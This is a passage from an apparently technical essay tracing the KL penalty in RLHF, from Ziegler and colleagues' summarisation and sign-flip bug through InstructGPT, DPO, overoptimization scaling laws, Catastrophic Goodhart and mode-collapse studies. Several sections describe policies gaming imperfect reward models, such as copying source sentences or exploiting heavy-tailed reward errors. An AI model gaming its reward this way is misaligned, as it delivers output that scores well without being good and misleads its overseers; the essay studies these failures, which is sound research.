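The summarisation results were more mixed. Labellers preferred summaries from the models trained on 60,000 comparisons to human-written reference summaries for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But the models copied 71 per cent of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98 per cent of those in their news summaries whole from the source. The first three sentences of the source did slightly better with the same labellers than the models' summaries.

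Copying did keep the summaries accurate. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that 26 of 30 sampled summaries were accurate on one dataset and 29 of 30 on the other, against 6 of 30 on each for the untuned model. The paper suggests that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and that some labellers may have checked for copying because it was quick. The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, probably because the untuned model already copied some of the time. This resembles the carbon chains in the molecule experiment, where the prior also gave the exploit a fairly high probability.

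Starting from a model first trained on human-written summaries reduced whole-sentence copying to 6 per cent on Reddit and 30 per cent on news. It also reduced accuracy, to 11 out of 30 on Reddit and 20 out of 30 on news. The choice of model that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to can matter as much as the strength of the penalty.

### The sign-flip bug

One accident separated the effect of the penalty from that of the reward. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, since reversing the whole of $R$ also turns the penalty into a bonus for leaving the prior:

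$$-R=-r+\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well. The result makes sense if the second reversal cancelled the first for that term only, so that training maximised

$$-r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

Training now pushed the policy toward the lowest-scoring text that stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

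The penalty had worked as intended. It keeps outputs probable under the prior, but a prior trained on a large sample of the web and books gives some probability to plenty of fluent text that nobody wants. When the reward is wrong in this way, the penalty can make the outcome worse by keeping the unwanted text fluent.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Its prior was a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries rather than a general language model. The team kept the penalty for two of its three purposes, to act as an entropy bonus and to keep outputs near texts that the reward model had seen. They no longer needed it for the third because the labellers now judged the whole summary instead of its style alone.

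They cited the 2019 dialogue study for the penalty. They cited *Sequence Tutor* only as an example of reinforcement learning on automatic metrics, so three years after publication it was already losing direct citations for the penalty.

Their policies did much better than the supervised ones. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. But the penalty weight $\beta$ still had to be right. When they trained policies with a range of $\beta$ values against an earlier reward model, the summaries improved with a little optimisation but got worse with a lot, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

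InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labellers, then used this supervised model as both the starting point and the prior. They applied the penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Their reinforcement-learning step followed Stiennon and colleagues, and they mentioned the 2019 dialogue study only as earlier work on human feedback.

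Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, training also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the KL penalty weight was not enough to fix this, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP.

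Mixing in some of the original pretraining worked better, using an extra term that raised the probability of ordinary text from the pretraining data. One likely reason is that the KL penalty measures drift only on the policy's answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect skills that those prompts seldom use. Bahdanau and colleagues used a similar remedy in 2016, but theirs needed a correct answer for every input, while OpenAI could use any text from the pretraining data.

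### What passed on and what did not

InstructGPT uses almost the same objective as Sequence Tutor, but without the Q-learning algorithms or hand-written rewards. These two changes are probably connected. Q-learning can reuse old data, which is valuable when each reward requires a live conversation. A reward model can score new text without further human input, so Ziegler and colleagues could train on two million texts with as few as 5,000 human comparisons. That made PPO practical, even though it needs fresh samples from the current policy.

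Jaques gave a similar account on TalkRL in 2023. She saw RLHF as using the same technique, but credited OpenAI with using a general reward model that could score new replies. Her 2019 bots had no such model and learned from reactions to particular replies. She thought OpenAI's approach scaled well because "you can sample it so many times". InstructGPT also treats a whole answer as a single action, while her methods chose one token at a time. She played down this difference because the probability of an answer is calculated from the probabilities of its tokens, so training changes the token probabilities in both cases.

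She still favors feedback that people give without being asked. Her example was a user who rephrases a prompt several times and then stops, presumably because the last answer was good enough. The comparisons used to train Ziegler's models and the rankings used to train InstructGPT did not include such signals.

Later accounts sometimes confuse the 2017 paper with the dialogue work. In the *Regularization* chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that this kind of penalty "was first applied to dialogue agents" and cites *Sequence Tutor*. The slides for Lambert's course repeat the description. But the 2017 experiments were on melodies and molecules, and Jaques told TalkRL that she had not been looking at language at the time. Lambert then cites the 2020 dialogue paper for fine-tuning pretrained models, so swapping the two citations would be more accurate.

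Other researchers also kept a learning policy close to data. Jaques and colleagues cite 2008 work by James Henderson, Oliver Lemon and Kallirroi Georgila, who combined reinforcement learning for dialogue with supervised learning that kept conversations near the training data. In 2017, Olivecrona and colleagues used a different loss for molecules and reached nearly the same optimum as KL control. Their paper discusses Jaques's method, so their work is a parallel development rather than a clear case of independent discovery. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, is a closer match from outside language. In 2019 its developers trained a policy on human games, then penalised the learning policy's KL divergence from it during reinforcement learning.

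## What the penalty does in language-model training since 2022

By 2022 the KL penalty was a standard part of RLHF, but few people understood why it worked. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offered an explanation that treats the reward as evidence.

### Reward as evidence

Without the penalty, a policy can always raise its expected reward by moving probability from one output to a higher-scoring one. The optimal policy therefore produces only the highest-scoring output, or several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this. Nobody would want a language model that could write only one text, even if that text really were the best.

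With the penalty, the optimum is the reweighted prior derived earlier, $\pi^*\propto\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the prior model. Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The prior model supplies the initial probabilities, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the updated distribution. An output that is rare under the prior needs stronger evidence to become common. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that the theory gives little help in choosing $\beta$.

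This reading separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. OpenAI's sign-flip bug specified a terrible target, which training then approximated well. The target can also be reached without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs many copies of an agent in parallel and uses a separate network to estimate their future reward. It repeatedly drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones, which approximates sampling from the posterior. With enough computation per task, this outperformed training the model's weights with reinforcement learning.

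Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves the same formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The formula that reward models use for labellers' choices depends only on differences between rewards. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO can therefore substitute the policy's own log ratios for the rewards and train the policy to predict labellers' choices, with no separate reward model.

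### How much protection against a flawed reward?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can optimise an imperfect reward before its outputs get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

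The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score was close to $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$.

Changing the penalty weight did not change the gold score at a given divergence, although the penalty raised the proxy score. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues therefore turned the penalty off in their other experiments, but they warned that their finding about the penalty might be sensitive to the training settings.

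They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Picking the best of 60,000 samples from a model produces a divergence of only about 10 nats, the limit that Ziegler and colleagues had set for happy continuations. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for a similar gain. DPO and its relatives are also prone to overoptimization, even though they leave out the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same type of curve.

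In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error. They proved that even a tiny divergence can be unsafe when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Suppose the chance that an answer drawn from the prior has a reward error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could copy the prior almost exactly but give an answer with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 and its KL divergence from the prior would be only about 0.0003 nats, but its answers would be no better. With a higher threshold and proportionally fewer such answers, the policy could get the same gain with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require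 a divergence of about 10 nats at any high threshold. The closed-form optimum also fails for heavy-tailed rewards, because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the prior, is infinite.

The best reply comes from the same paper, in which Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly, but the best they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.03. Even with a heavy tail, training might never find the harmful policies, and a bounded reward rules them out.

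Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell. The errors are probably not independent of true value, since text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad. The penalty alone therefore can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

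### When a program checks the answer

Much recent training uses rewards that a program can compute, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. These rewards are bounded and harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less reason to use a KL penalty.

Published recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm (2024) samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It includes a KL penalty, which DeepSeek kept when training R1, its 2025 reasoning model. DAPO, an open recipe from the same year, dropped the penalty to let the policy explore further and to save memory. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues note in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL term as well.

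The formula shows when the penalty should matter. If the prior solves a problem with probability $q$, the optimal policy solves it with probability

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{q\,e^{1/\beta}+1-q}.$$

| Prior's success rate | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2% | 99.8% |

A moderate penalty barely hurts performance on problems the model can already sometimes solve, but it can hold the policy back on very hard ones. *SAGE* (2026) raises this concern, describing the penalty as achieving stability by limiting exploration to what the prior already supports. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that the penalty makes the policy imitate the prior's whole distribution. They propose instead to constrain the policy's support, the range of outputs it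 can produce.

Shah and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1, and smaller values worked better. In a code-reasoning test with a third model, training without a penalty worked best. In these experiments, the models were trained on answers from the current policy. Large training runs often use answers from slightly older versions of the policy to avoid leaving hardware idle. When Shah and colleagues reproduced this lag on a number puzzle, training without a penalty became unstable, and a $\beta$ of only 0.005 stabilized it.

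In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the KL penalty but correct its gradient and periodically update the prior model. Their method scored up to 6 percentage points above DAPO on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition. The method also changes how updates are weighted and clipped, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain. Because the prior changes, the penalty does less to keep the model close to the original, as in Rawlik and colleagues' algorithm.

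The penalty has a clearer role when no program can check the answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. A policy could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time. The method therefore excludes the final answer from training and applies the KL penalty to the reasoning before it, so the penalty for collapsed reasoning grows with its length.

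### Estimating the penalty changes it

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible answers, so training code estimates it from samples. For each token, two common estimators are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\rho},\qquad k_3=\frac{\rho}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\rho}{\pi}.$$

The estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the KL divergence over the policy's samples, but $k_3$ usually varies less. Early RLHF subtracted $k_1$ from the reward. GRPO instead adds $k_3$ to the loss, which the optimiser reduces by differentiating it directly.

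An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient, because changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. The clearest example is putting $k_1$ in the loss. Its average gradient is $\sum\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum\pi=0$, since probabilities sum to one, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the prior.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward is worse. Suppose the prior gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy has reduced it to 0.01. Here $k_1$ is −3.9, so subtracting it raises the reward and encourages the policy to use the token again. But $k_3$ is about 45, and subtracting that makes the token even rarer. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, using $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried.

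Putting $k_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, trained stably but gives a different gradient from Sequence Tutor's penalty. At each token it follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the prior's choices, while Sequence Tutor uses the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's. The original method of putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient and produced better models. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen scored on average 6 per cent higher in relative terms on maths and 19 per cent higher on science questions outside the training task. Llama scored 16 and 4 per cent higher.

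The ranking of estimators may depend on the type of model. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which covers models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, $k_3$ caused sudden spikes in the gradient, while an estimator based on the squared log ratio stayed stable.

### Closeness and forgetting

Some of the best evidence for staying close to the prior comes from training without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning on given answers or reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL term. They then tested unrelated skills, including programming and general knowledge. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance. Supervised models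 that did equally well on the new task lost much more, especially after training on maths.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. The network's forward KL divergence from the original, measured only on the digit task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Reverse KL explained 93 per cent, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, forward KL explained 71 per cent.

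To test the explanation directly, they also computed which correct labelling of the digits was closest to the original network's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, which keeps changes small.

This supports the penalty's aim of keeping the model close to the original more than it supports the penalty itself, since reinforcement learning stayed close without one. The link between staying close and keeping skills may also be weaker in larger models and broader training, since a stronger penalty did not fully restore the skills InstructGPT had lost.

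### Closeness and variety

Korbak and colleagues presented the penalty as the cure for collapse onto a few outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the penalised optimum can itself be narrow. For any two outputs,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

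At $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two outputs that were equally likely before training makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If both rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers, the rarer answer stays as rare relative to the common one as it was before training, whatever the value of $\beta$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because every output keeps some probability. The two results are compatible, but a probability of $10^{-43}$ makes no difference in practice.

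GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B for writing either "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually "1", which was more likely under the prior. The formula explains only part of this result. The optimum should preserve the prior's ratio between the two answers, so the training process must have narrowed the output further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such narrowing to the pursuit of average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another possible reason, which is that a weak penalty drives a network towards a few correct answers when it can't represent the ideal mixture of them.

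Others blame the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL favours a single peak of the target distribution and that forward KL would cover all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also propose alternatives to reverse KL, because training often makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

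*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this remedy has limits. Suppose the best strategy has a 20 per cent share under the prior, and all the others earn the same lower reward. With a forward KL penalty, the best strategy makes up over 99 per cent of the output once its reward is about $80\beta$ higher than theirs, compared with about $6\beta$ for reverse KL. At $\beta=0.001$, a lead of 0.08 is enough even with forward KL.

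GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, MARA, picks a good output that is common under the prior, then gives each other good output a bonus of $\beta$ times the log of how many times rarer it is. At the optimum, all good outputs are equally likely. In the number test, many runs produced "1" and "2" almost equally often. In a creative chat task, the better version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. It also scored higher on a separate reward model. In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, which builds on Olivecrona and colleagues' method.

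MARA loses some of the prior's protection in return. Once an output passes the reward threshold, MARA no longer penalizes it for being rare under the prior. If the reward is wrong, an exploit that the prior would almost never produce becomes as likely as an ordinary good answer.
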